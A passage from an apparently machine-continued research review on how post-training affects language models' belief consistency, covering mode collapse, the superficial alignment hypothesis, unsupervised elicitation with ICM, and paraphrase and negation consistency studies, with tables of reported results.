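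A 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across four prompts, the next-token probabilities of code-davinci-002, the right base model for the comparison, were not clearly more spread out than those of the trained models. One commenter objected that this measure can miss the kind of sameness people notice, because a model may have many choices at each word and still reach the same outcome every time. He recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, and he found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than its predecessor's. Neither side's evidence was systematic, but the objection matters for beliefs because a dozen differently worded replies can all express the same opinion.

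In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing of models' responses to aligning models with human outputs and preferences. They cite *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with the public's. Polls are a useful test because the public's answers show how much disagreement a model ought to reproduce.

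Lanchantin and colleagues also cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), by Kirk and colleagues. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), by Skobelev, Fithian and Han, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts, but found no meaningful difference in diversity when the model was following general instructions. The similarity across different texts is more informative, and probably comes from a shared style, since what a model believes about one text gives it no reason to write about another in the same way.

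### Collapse among equally good answers

The concentration described so far occurs when one response earns a higher reward than another. If two responses earn the same reward, the formula keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the starting model. For example, a correct answer that was ten times less likely than another stays ten times less likely, no matter how weak the penalty is. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a second cause of low diversity.

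Lanchantin and colleagues found that, in practice, training can make output even less varied. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Across 10,000 samples, it gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They then trained it further with DPO, treating every correctly formatted description as equally good, and its descriptions became less varied. They point out that if training maximizes only reward, putting all the probability on one of several equally good responses is an optimal solution, because including the others wouldn't increase the reward.

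Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theory of why training would actually move towards such a solution. They study a simplified learner that picks one of several outcomes and follows the gradient of its average reward. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two outcomes, and let a₁ and a₂ be their advantages, meaning how far each one's reward exceeds the current average. Then

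*rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂*

An outcome's update is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so common outcomes get larger updates. Suppose a model answers NBC 30% of the time, ABC 10% of the time, and gives a useless reply the other 60%. The rater doesn't know which network is right, so both answers get a reward of 1, while useless replies get 0. The average reward is 0.4, so each answer's advantage (its reward minus the average) is 0.6. The update is 0.18 for NBC and 0.06 for ABC, so NBC's lead grows even though the rater has no preference between them.

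Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid where two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. They used GRPO, a standard training method that compares each sampled answer with the average of its group. The agent reached both destinations early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. They also trained language models on three kinds of reasoning problem that have several valid answers. After GRPO, samples from the models covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often its answer appeared, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. The size of this improvement is good evidence that the feedback loop was a cause of the narrowing in these tasks.

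Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards, goes too far. If all possible replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and by their own equation nothing changes. In the example, the pull towards NBC also weakens as the useless replies disappear. With a KL penalty, the objective is no longer just average reward, and its best solution would keep NBC and ABC at their original ratio of 3 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula describes where training should end with the penalty, whereas Sinha and colleagues describe the pressure from reward during training. They accept that a penalty opposes this pressure but argue that developers have to tune it carefully.

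For factual questions, the theory matters most when raters can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. For each wording of a question, the model may then settle on whichever answer it already gave slightly more often, even if that answer differs between wordings.

### Evidence that collapse is not inevitable

Skobelev and colleagues dispute that low diversity is an inherent result of fine-tuning. They measure the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match, and divide it by the probability that two people's responses match. If people split 60 to 40 on a question and a model says yes 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.905 ÷ 0.52 = 1.74. A ratio above 1 means too little diversity, and a ratio below 1 means too much.

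They tested four small Gemma and Qwen models on three large opinion surveys, telling each model which demographic group to answer for. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. A little fine-tuning on real people's answers made Qwen3.5-2B worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. But after fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

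On programming problems, before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than humans did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model's matching probability differs from its target's by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence between the two. A model that imitates its training examples closely enough must therefore reproduce their diversity. Training on a small dataset can raise or lower the model's diversity, depending on how its starting distribution overlaps with the target.

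This is a good reply to the claim that post-training always narrows a model, but a weaker one to the surface-uniformity view. The models that Skobelev and colleagues call base models had already been instruction-tuned, so their experiments don't show what the original post-training did. Three of the four models were already too uniform on the surveys before this further fine-tuning. The results also concern supervised fine-tuning on varied human answers, whereas an assistant that learns well from examples in a single house style will produce a narrow range of output. Skobelev and colleagues accept that reward-based training can reduce diversity however much preference data there is. Other causes of narrowing include raters' preference for typical-sounding text. Model families also differ in which stage of post-training narrows them most.

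Restoring diversity to a model's output wouldn't unify its beliefs either. If a model outputs "yes" 60% of the time because 60% of the public would answer yes, it is reproducing a disagreement between people and may have no single judgement of its own.

### Stable answers that don't fit together

If surface uniformity is right, post-training should make a model's answer to each question more stable without making its answers to negations and related claims more consistent with each other to the same degree. This prediction follows from training that rewards each response separately. The studies of mode collapse described above don't test it, because they measure how varied a model's outputs are, for one prompt or across several, and not whether its answers to a claim and its negation are compatible.

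Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.60 to "*Seinfeld* originally aired on NBC" and 0.55 to its negation, a negation gap of 0.15. Post-training that merely strengthened both leanings might raise them to 0.98 and 0.97. Repeated answers to either question would then agree almost every time, but the gap would grow to 0.95. If the base model had leaned against the negation, the same strengthening would have produced two confident, compatible answers. On the surface-uniformity view, the share of claims whose top answer is compatible with the top answer for their negation should therefore stay about the same. If post-training unifies beliefs, that share should rise.

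Paraphrases are less useful for telling the views apart. Two paraphrases of a question often lead to the same response, and raters will tend to reward it both times, so paraphrase consistency could rise on either view. A model could also appear coherent just by avoiding a definite answer. If it replies "there is no one answer" to both "are bugs real?" and "are bugs imaginary?", it hasn't contradicted itself, but it hasn't revealed a belief about bugs. A fair test would have to require a definite answer or count evasions separately.

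## The view that beliefs form in pretraining and post-training changes their expression

The third view is that the base model already separates true statements from false ones, because doing so helps it predict text, and that post-training teaches it when and how to say so. A post-trained model may therefore answer more consistently than its base version without having learned anything new about what is true. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025), for instance, found that the truth direction is very similar in base and post-trained models. If this view is right, people overstate both what post-training adds and what it destroys, because much of the coherence was there beforehand, and a model that flatters a user or declines to answer may still have a judgement it isn't expressing.

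Suppose a base model has an internal score of +1 for "*Seinfeld* originally aired on NBC" and −1 for its negation, where a positive score means that it represents the statement as true. Suppose also that the prompt's format makes "true" a likely next word for any statement, adding 2 to both scores. If the totals of 3 and 1 are log-odds, the model gives "true" a probability of 0.95 for the claim and 0.73 for the negation. These answers contradict each other, with a negation gap of 0.68. If post-training removes the added 2, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27 and the gap disappears, even though the internal scores haven't changed.

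### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of this view. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (the paper's word for post-training) teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses in the style of a helpful assistant, without preference optimisation. On 300 test prompts, people judged its responses at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. It also tended to beat a Llama model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

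These results show that a base model needs little training to become a usable assistant. They are weaker evidence about beliefs, because the raters compared one response per prompt and nobody checked whether answers to different prompts agreed. A thousand examples in one voice might also be enough to make the model settle on one speaker, so the view that post-training unifies beliefs can explain the results equally well.

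Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and post-trained models token by token. They had a post-trained model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the post-trained model's next token. Over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Lin and colleagues reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were "shifted", meaning that the base model ranked them outside its top three.

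Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Words that carried facts mostly remained the model's top choice. In one answer, the base model could supply the key word, "Chihuahua", once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The base and post-trained models also differed less as an answer went on.

This is good evidence that the base model has the facts, but it doesn't settle the dispute about consistency. The base model was reading the assistant's own words, and a polite opening is strong evidence about who is speaking, so the mixture-of-speakers model predicts much the same convergence. A small share of tokens can also determine the whole judgement, since the reply to a true-or-false question has one decisive token and a "However" can reverse a paragraph. Ranks also don't show changes in probability. A token that rises from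 40% to 99% stays in first place, even though the surface-uniformity view is about this kind of concentration.

Lin and colleagues then tried replacing post-training with a fixed prompt, called URIAL, which contains general instructions and as few as three worked examples in an assistant's style. In their tests, base models given this prompt matched or beat the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B and the RLHF-trained version of Llama 2 70B. This suggests that comparisons of consistency would be fairer if the base model were first given a prompt of this kind. If the gap in consistency then closes, post-training wasn't necessary for the added consistency.

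### Later tests of the hypothesis

The models in both studies date from 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Later work disputes how far the hypothesis extends. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a model picks up the style and format of a task from about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but that its reasoning keeps improving with more examples. It also reports that post-training can help a model learn and use facts from after its pretraining cutoff. This second finding is the more serious problem for the third view, because training that can add facts can presumably change beliefs too.

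*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a base model gains from a change to its final output layer. Such a change was enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but it left a gap on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA gap is a problem for the view that the base model already has the right judgement and only needs to express it. However, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to require that existing knowledge be readable by a single layer.

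Vergara-Browne and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from vague terms like "knowledge", and propose a measure to replace them:

*complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ*

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or adjustments to the model's parameters. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short programs and used the lengths of the best ones as upper bounds.

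On grade-school mathematics, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Reaching a base model's best score usually took a much longer program. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits, whereas its post-trained version improved little with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Post-training therefore made good performance possible with much shorter programs, which fits the third view. But it also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for a smaller model, SmolLM3. Developers had included the training data for this task in the post-training of both models, which may explain part of the effect.

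The small size of an update is also poor evidence about whether beliefs have changed. One bit is enough to tell a model to reverse all its true-or-false answers, and one sentence can tell it to answer as a conspiracy theorist. A small update therefore shows that the model already had the information it needed for its new answers, but not whether that information was consistent.

The stage of post-training probably matters too. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), which used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, found that a little instruction tuning was enough to teach the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. The hypothesis looks more convincing for instruction tuning than for the later stages of post-training.

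### Searching a base model for judgements that fit together

None of these tests asks whether a base model's judgements cohere. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, come closer with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It takes a set of unlabelled statements and searches for true-or-false labels that a base model finds mutually predictable, meaning that the model could guess each label from all the others. The search tries to maximise

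*α × Σ log P(label i | all other statements and their labels) − number of contradictions*

where α sets the weight of predictability. The second term is there because calling every statement true would make the labels perfectly predictable.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing statements. In the first pair, the statements are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. The contradiction rule requires one true statement in each pair. Given what the model has learned about the word "harmless", labeling the statement that favors honesty "true" makes "true" a more likely label for the statement that favors correct code, and vice versa.

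The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a statement, gives it the label to which the base model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps the new label if the total score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. It can also return to a statement and correct an earlier mistake.

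Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama base models on the labels they had found and tested them on new items. The tasks were checking solutions to math problems (GSM8K), judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). For comparison, they trained on supplied labels and on labels from GPT-4o, and tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that trains a probe to assign opposite truth values to contradictory statements.

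| Accuracy (%) | ICM labels | Supplied labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdworkers) | 65.2 | 53.0 |

When Wen and colleagues asked the base models directly, the answers were often no more accurate than guessing, so they badly understated what the models could distinguish. If the models' underlying judgements had been inconsistent, labels that predicted one another should not have matched the truth. The ICM labels also worked much better as examples in a prompt than randomly altered labels that were equally accurate. This result is the strongest argument for coherence before post-training, because it suggests that the ICM labels matched a concept the model already had.

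ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance because the model doesn't connect a poem's quality with the sun. Anthropic's *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a forum post announcing the method, adds that ICM can't handle long inputs and gives people limited control over the result. Wen and colleagues also couldn't rule out that Llama had seen some of the test data in pretraining, though they thought this was unlikely to explain the results.

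### What the search actually finds

In a follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods do almost as well. They put a few examples with random labels, half true and half false, into the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the base model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about which statements are true, so they must help by clarifying the task or the answer format. In the *Seinfeld* example, a balanced set of labels might remove the added 2. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, and correcting contradictions among them, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

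This supports the idea that base models have more knowledge than their outputs show, but it weakens the argument that their judgements are coherent, because most of the improvement doesn't require a search for mutually predictable labels. One of the researchers behind ICM later added a note to Anthropic's post saying he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability explained the improvement.

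Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the contradiction check behind the TruthfulQA result relied on the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The check forced all of these to have the same label, so if a model recognised one as false, the others were labelled correctly too. They also had trouble reproducing ICM, whose label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the simple methods gained less or nothing. They infer that larger training runs probably teach the model something new.

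The labels that fit together best may also track something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama base model political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, almost every method they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They tested simpler methods related to ICM, not ICM itself, so the result is more a warning about the approach than a direct refutation.

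*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to find the labels that would best fit a Democrat, a Republican or the typical resident of a given country, then used those labels as examples to steer a chat model. On American political questions, the chat model predicted each group's majority answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when the examples came from real survey answers. The same base model supplied a usable set of opinions for both Democrats and Republicans, although the two groups disagree about a great deal. Finding one coherent set therefore doesn't show that the model has only one, and the mixture-of-speakers model would lead us to expect several.

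*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherent answers are often accurate. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and shows that maximising it amounts to preferring answers with a short description under the pretrained model. This guards against overfitting, as a preference for simple explanations does. But how well it works depends on how closely the pretrained model approximates the process that produced the data, so a common, simple misconception could presumably score as well as the truth.

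The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the third view. Base models can distinguish true from false much better than their direct answers suggest, and sometimes a few examples are enough to make their answers show this. It is still unclear whether they have one coherent set of judgements about the world or several that different prompts bring out.

### Refusals before post-training

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a direction in activation space taken from the chat version could also induce refusals in the base version. Post-training had apparently strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had.

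These base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts or instruction data in their pretraining text. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its internal mechanism seemed to differ more from its chat version's. Du likewise found that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to post-trained models. A reply under Kissane and colleagues' post reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and 100% when the prompt described a helpful, polite assistant. Refusal is a behaviour rather than a belief, but this difference shows that results from a single prompt can badly misrepresent what a base model is disposed to do.

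### What the three views predict

To tell the views apart, researchers need to test the base model both with an ordinary prompt and with a few examples that make the task clear. Under both the surface-uniformity and expression views, post-training leaves the underlying judgements largely unchanged. The two views differ on how coherent those judgements were before post-training.

| Measurement | Belief unification | Surface uniformity | Changed expression |
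|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Top answers agree more often after post-training, even against a well-prompted base model. | Samples agree more often, mainly because each prompt produces less varied output. | Agreement rises against an ordinary prompt, but most of the gain disappears when the base model gets a good one. |
| Negations | A claim and its negation get compatible answers more often. | Answers become more confident, but the share of compatible pairs stays about the same. | A well-prompted base model already gives mostly compatible answers, and post-training adds little. |
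| Related claims | Answers come to fit a single set of beliefs. | Each answer is steadier, but the set fits together no better. | The set fits together about as well as in a well-prompted base model, except where post-training taught new facts. |
| Internal representations | One representation of truth comes to work across wordings and subjects, and to control the answers. | Representations stay as fragmented as they were, while the output narrows. | The base model already has a usable representation of truth, which survives post-training; its link to the output changes. |

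## Whether consistency scores rise after post-training

Instruction tuning usually makes a model's answers to factual questions slightly more consistent across paraphrases. Two studies found that post-trained models were often less consistent than their base versions on questions about values and in open-ended answers. The evidence on negation is weaker and shows no general improvement. Most of these comparisons use models from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning. In almost every comparison, accuracy or prompt format also differed between the base and post-trained models, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

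### Ten instruction-tuned versions of one model

Fierro and colleagues compared the original LLaMA-7B with ten versions that another team had instruction-tuned, each on a different dataset. The datasets ranged from about 15,000 instructions written by Databricks employees to 210,000 examples from conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides. The other team used the same training procedure and format each time, so differences among the ten versions should come from the data.

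Fierro and colleagues used three tests for the comparison. ParaRel uses factual sentence patterns. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from mathematics to law, and they gave it with three different instructions. BECEL is a set of language tasks with paraphrased and negated versions of each item.

| Measure (%, except spread) | LLaMA-7B | Range of the ten tuned versions | Their average |
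|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel consistency | 81.9 | 80.5 to 84.8 | 83.3 |
| ParaRel accuracy | 71.8 | 69.6 to 73.6 | 72.0 |
| MMLU spread (points, lower is better) | 1.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU accuracy | 31.1 | 33.6 to 45.3 | 41.8 |
| BECEL paraphrase consistency | 84.7 | 84.8 to 89.4 | 86.4 |
| BECEL negation consistency | 42.3 | 42.8 to 51.9 | 47.3 |

The ParaRel gains are small. LLaMA's score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across three prompts, so Fierro and colleagues treated only larger differences as significant. Six of the ten tuned versions improved by more than 1.4 points. The version trained on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, scored 1.4 points below the base model. The tuned versions' scores varied less from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.8. This could reflect greater consistency across prompts, but the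 tuned versions received different prompts from the base model.

All ten versions had a smaller spread on MMLU than the base model. However, the base model's spread was only 1.6 points, and its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Fierro and colleagues ran the same tests on two other pairs. ParaRel consistency was 75.5% for T5-XL and 80.1% for Flan-T5-XL, its instruction-tuned version. Falcon-7B's consistency fell from 76.2% to 72.2% after instruction tuning, and its MMLU spread stayed at 3.8 points. Fierro and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have suited Falcon. If they are right, a poorly suited prompt can easily produce a difference as large as the gains they found for LLaMA.

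### Why the tuned models might be more consistent

Fierro and colleagues also took the vector that each model computes at the end of a sentence and measured how similar these vectors were for paraphrases and for unrelated or merely similar-looking sentences. They subtracted the second figure from the first, so a larger gap means that the model distinguishes shared meaning from mere resemblance more clearly. On ParaRel, the gap was 0.474 for LLaMA and between 0.513 and 0.629 for the tuned versions. It also grew in every tuned version on MRPC, a set of news sentences. On TaPaCo, a collection of everyday sentences, it grew in all but two tuned versions. It fell from 0.140 to 0.108 in the version trained on ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and stayed at 0.140 in another.

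Models with larger gaps didn't reliably give more consistent answers. The version trained on written-out reasoning had one of the largest gaps on ParaRel, at 0.615, but its consistency was the same as LLaMA's. The ShareGPT version had the smallest gap of the ten but was 1.9 points more consistent than LLaMA. The measure is also unrelated to truth, since a model could represent two wordings of a false claim very similarly and remain undecided about whether the claim is true.

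In their second analysis, Fierro and colleagues used an earlier account of how a language model recalls a fact and looked for changes at each step. In that account, a model completing "Seinfeld originally aired on" first collects information associated with *Seinfeld*. It then passes on the relation, here between a show and its network, and finally extracts the answer, NBC.

For the subject, the researchers converted the model's internal state at the last word of the name into the 50 tokens it most strongly suggested, then counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages that mentioned the subject. All ten tuned versions produced more relevant tokens than LLaMA did. For the relation, the researchers found no evidence of improvement. For the last step, they counted how often the top candidate from an attention layer, which moves information between words, matched the model's final answer. Among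 the tuned versions, this rate correlated with ParaRel consistency, with coefficients between 0.65 and 0.93 in several middle and later layers.

Fierro and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's recall of facts about a subject, and that consistency improves as long as tuning doesn't damage the extraction step. This would explain why the OpenAssistant version had better recall than LLaMA but wasn't more consistent. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on correlations across ten models that share one base. It also differs from the mixture-of-speakers argument, because answers could agree more often if facts became easier to retrieve, even if the model hadn't narrowed to a single speaker.

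### Questions about values

The results were quite different for questions about values. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, counting paraphrases and translations. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. They measured how much the probabilities a model gave to each answer changed across paraphrases of a question or across related questions on a topic. A score of 0 means no change. With two possible answers, a complete reversal gives the maximum score of about 0.46.

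Post-trained models were less consistent across related questions. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on controversial American topics, with human participants for comparison, were:

| Inconsistency within a topic | Average | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, post-trained | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

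The post-trained Llama 3 took the same side on every question about women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to a complete reversal. The base version scored about 0.1 on women's rights and 0.2 on euthanasia. Across paraphrases, the base models were also more consistent than their post-trained versions, except for Llama 3 70B, whose post-trained version was more consistent.

These scores don't necessarily mean that post-training made the model's opinions less coherent. A model counts as having changed sides if it answers "yes" when asked whether euthanasia should be legal and "yes" when asked whether people could misuse legal euthanasia, but plenty of people hold both opinions. Moore and colleagues expected less agreement within topics than across paraphrases, because someone may oppose euthanasia morally but not legally. Their human participants were also less consistent than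 either version of Llama 3, although limiting the participants to yes-or-no answers probably exaggerated their inconsistency.

A tendency to answer "yes" may also have affected the comparison between topics. "Yes" is the supportive answer to all the women's rights questions that the paper lists, so a model that always answered "yes" would look perfectly consistent. On euthanasia, "yes" is supportive for some questions and opposing for others. This tendency can't fully explain the difference between topics, though, because the income inequality questions are also mixed and models answered them quite consistently.

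A more serious problem is that the measure gives good scores to models with no clear opinion. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another, while its post-trained version gives 95% and 5%. Both models change their top answer. Moore and colleagues derived their measure from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on which lower means more consistent. That divergence is 0.03 bits for the base model and 0.71 for the post-trained one.

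Moore and colleagues wanted their measure to distinguish a model that is always evenly divided from one that is certain of opposite answers at different times. This is reasonable for measuring how much a model's output changes, but it means that a base model can score well because it never leans far in either direction. Llama 3's narrow range of base scores would fit this explanation. The paper therefore gives good evidence that post-trained models change their stated positions more sharply, but much weaker evidence that base models have more coherent values.

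### Sensitivity to wording and to layout

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured sensitivity in a way that also works for long answers. They gave a model many versions of the same prompt and recorded its response to each one. They then checked how much the probability of each response changed when they swapped its prompt for another version. If xᵢ and xⱼ are two versions of the prompt and yⱼ is the response to xⱼ, the score is

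*sensitivity = average over pairs of | log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ) | ÷ number of tokens in yⱼ*

They tested four pairs of base and post-trained models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset, without worked examples. The scores for paraphrased prompts were:

| Sensitivity to paraphrase (lower is better) | Multiple choice, base | Multiple choice, post-trained | Open-ended, base | Open-ended, post-trained |
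|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.249 | 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.242 | 0.296 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.189 | 0.831 | 0.281 | 0.633 |

Post-training increased sensitivity to paraphrase in seven of the eight comparisons. With natural logarithms, the open-ended scores for Llama 2 mean that changing the wording typically changed the probability by a factor of about 1.3 per token in the base model and 1.9 in the post-trained one. But scores varied a lot between sets of prompts, so the small multiple-choice differences for Llama and Mistral may not mean much.

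Changing the layout of the prompt produced almost the opposite result. Post-training reduced sensitivity to the template in six of the eight comparisons, left it unchanged in one and increased it in one. Researchers would therefore probably conclude that post-training makes models more stable if they changed only the template, and less stable if they changed only the wording.

The open-ended results are hard to interpret as evidence about beliefs. Suppose a post-trained model answers one wording of a question with "*Seinfeld* premiered on NBC" and another with "It first aired on NBC", each time giving its response a probability close to 1. Each response will be very unlikely under the other wording, so the model will get a high sensitivity score even though it named the same network both times. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that responses with the same meaning can have very different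 probabilities. The multiple-choice results avoid most of this problem, and only OLMo 7B shows a large increase in them.

They also found that adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced sensitivity significantly. This somewhat supports the view that post-training mainly changes how a model expresses its beliefs, since a single example can make answers more stable without any training.

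### Negation

Fierro and colleagues found that average negation consistency on BECEL rose from 42.3% to 47.3% with instruction tuning. But before testing, they fine-tuned every model, including LLaMA, on each task, so the "base" model had also received some post-training. They were therefore testing whether earlier instruction tuning still helped after both kinds of model had learned the task.

The average also conceals large differences between tasks. A model counted as consistent if its verdict changed when the item was negated:

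| Share of verdicts that changed (%) | LLaMA-7B | Average of the ten tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| RTE: the same question, with other texts | 47.1 | 58.7 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 32.1 | 39.0 |
| WiC: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 6.9 | 9.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from RTE and MRPC. On SNLI, six of the ten tuned versions did slightly worse than LLaMA. On WiC, every version kept its original verdict at least 88% of the time. If instruction tuning had taught the models a general rule about negation, we would expect the improvement to be more even across datasets. Some failures to change a verdict also result from an earlier mistake, as Jang and Lukasiewicz's results for ChatGPT showed.

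The negation scores for the other two pairs are unclear because the paper gives two incompatible sets of figures. In its summary, T5 and Flan-T5 both score above 99%, but in its detailed results they average about 28% and 66%. For Falcon, the summary gives 99.6% both before and after tuning, while the detailed results show a rise from about 35% to 40%.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested how 17 models handle negation, without fine-tuning them on the task. They collected 693 statements from questionnaires about personality, values and attitudes, and asked the models whether they agreed with each one. They then reversed the statements in two ways, by inserting a word such as "not" or by rephrasing them without an explicit negation. For example, "I enjoy parties" could become "I don't enjoy parties" or "I find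 parties unpleasant". A consistent model should change its answer in both cases.

Of the 15 models that gave enough usable answers, ten scored near or below the 50% expected from random answers. The five that did better on both kinds of negation were Flan-T5-Large, Flan-T5-XL, BLOOMZ-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five are post-trained, but Shu and colleagues didn't test their base versions, so size or pretraining could explain the difference. The only models tested in both base and chat versions were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Neither chat version was among the five, so post-training wasn't enough to make Llama 2 reliably consistent under negation.

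Every model did worse when the reversed statement contained no explicit negation. A model could do well on explicit negations by learning to change its answer whenever a statement contains "not", without comparing the two statements. Consistency on explicit negations alone is therefore weak evidence of a single underlying judgement.

Shu and colleagues also tested whether giving a model a persona made it more consistent. They told ten models to answer as a normal person, as someone with a specific personality, or as someone with a list of 35 traits. On average, all these prompts reduced negation consistency, and the 35-trait list caused one of the largest drops. Consistency sometimes improved on questions directly related to the persona, such as extroversion questions for an extrovert.

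This is a problem for a simple version of the belief-unification argument, which predicts that fixing the speaker makes answers more coherent. It isn't decisive, because a short description may not fix the speaker as firmly as training does, and the open models had at most 13 billion parameters. "You are a normal person" barely narrows down who is speaking, though the list of 35 traits should have narrowed it down considerably.

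### How accuracy raises agreement

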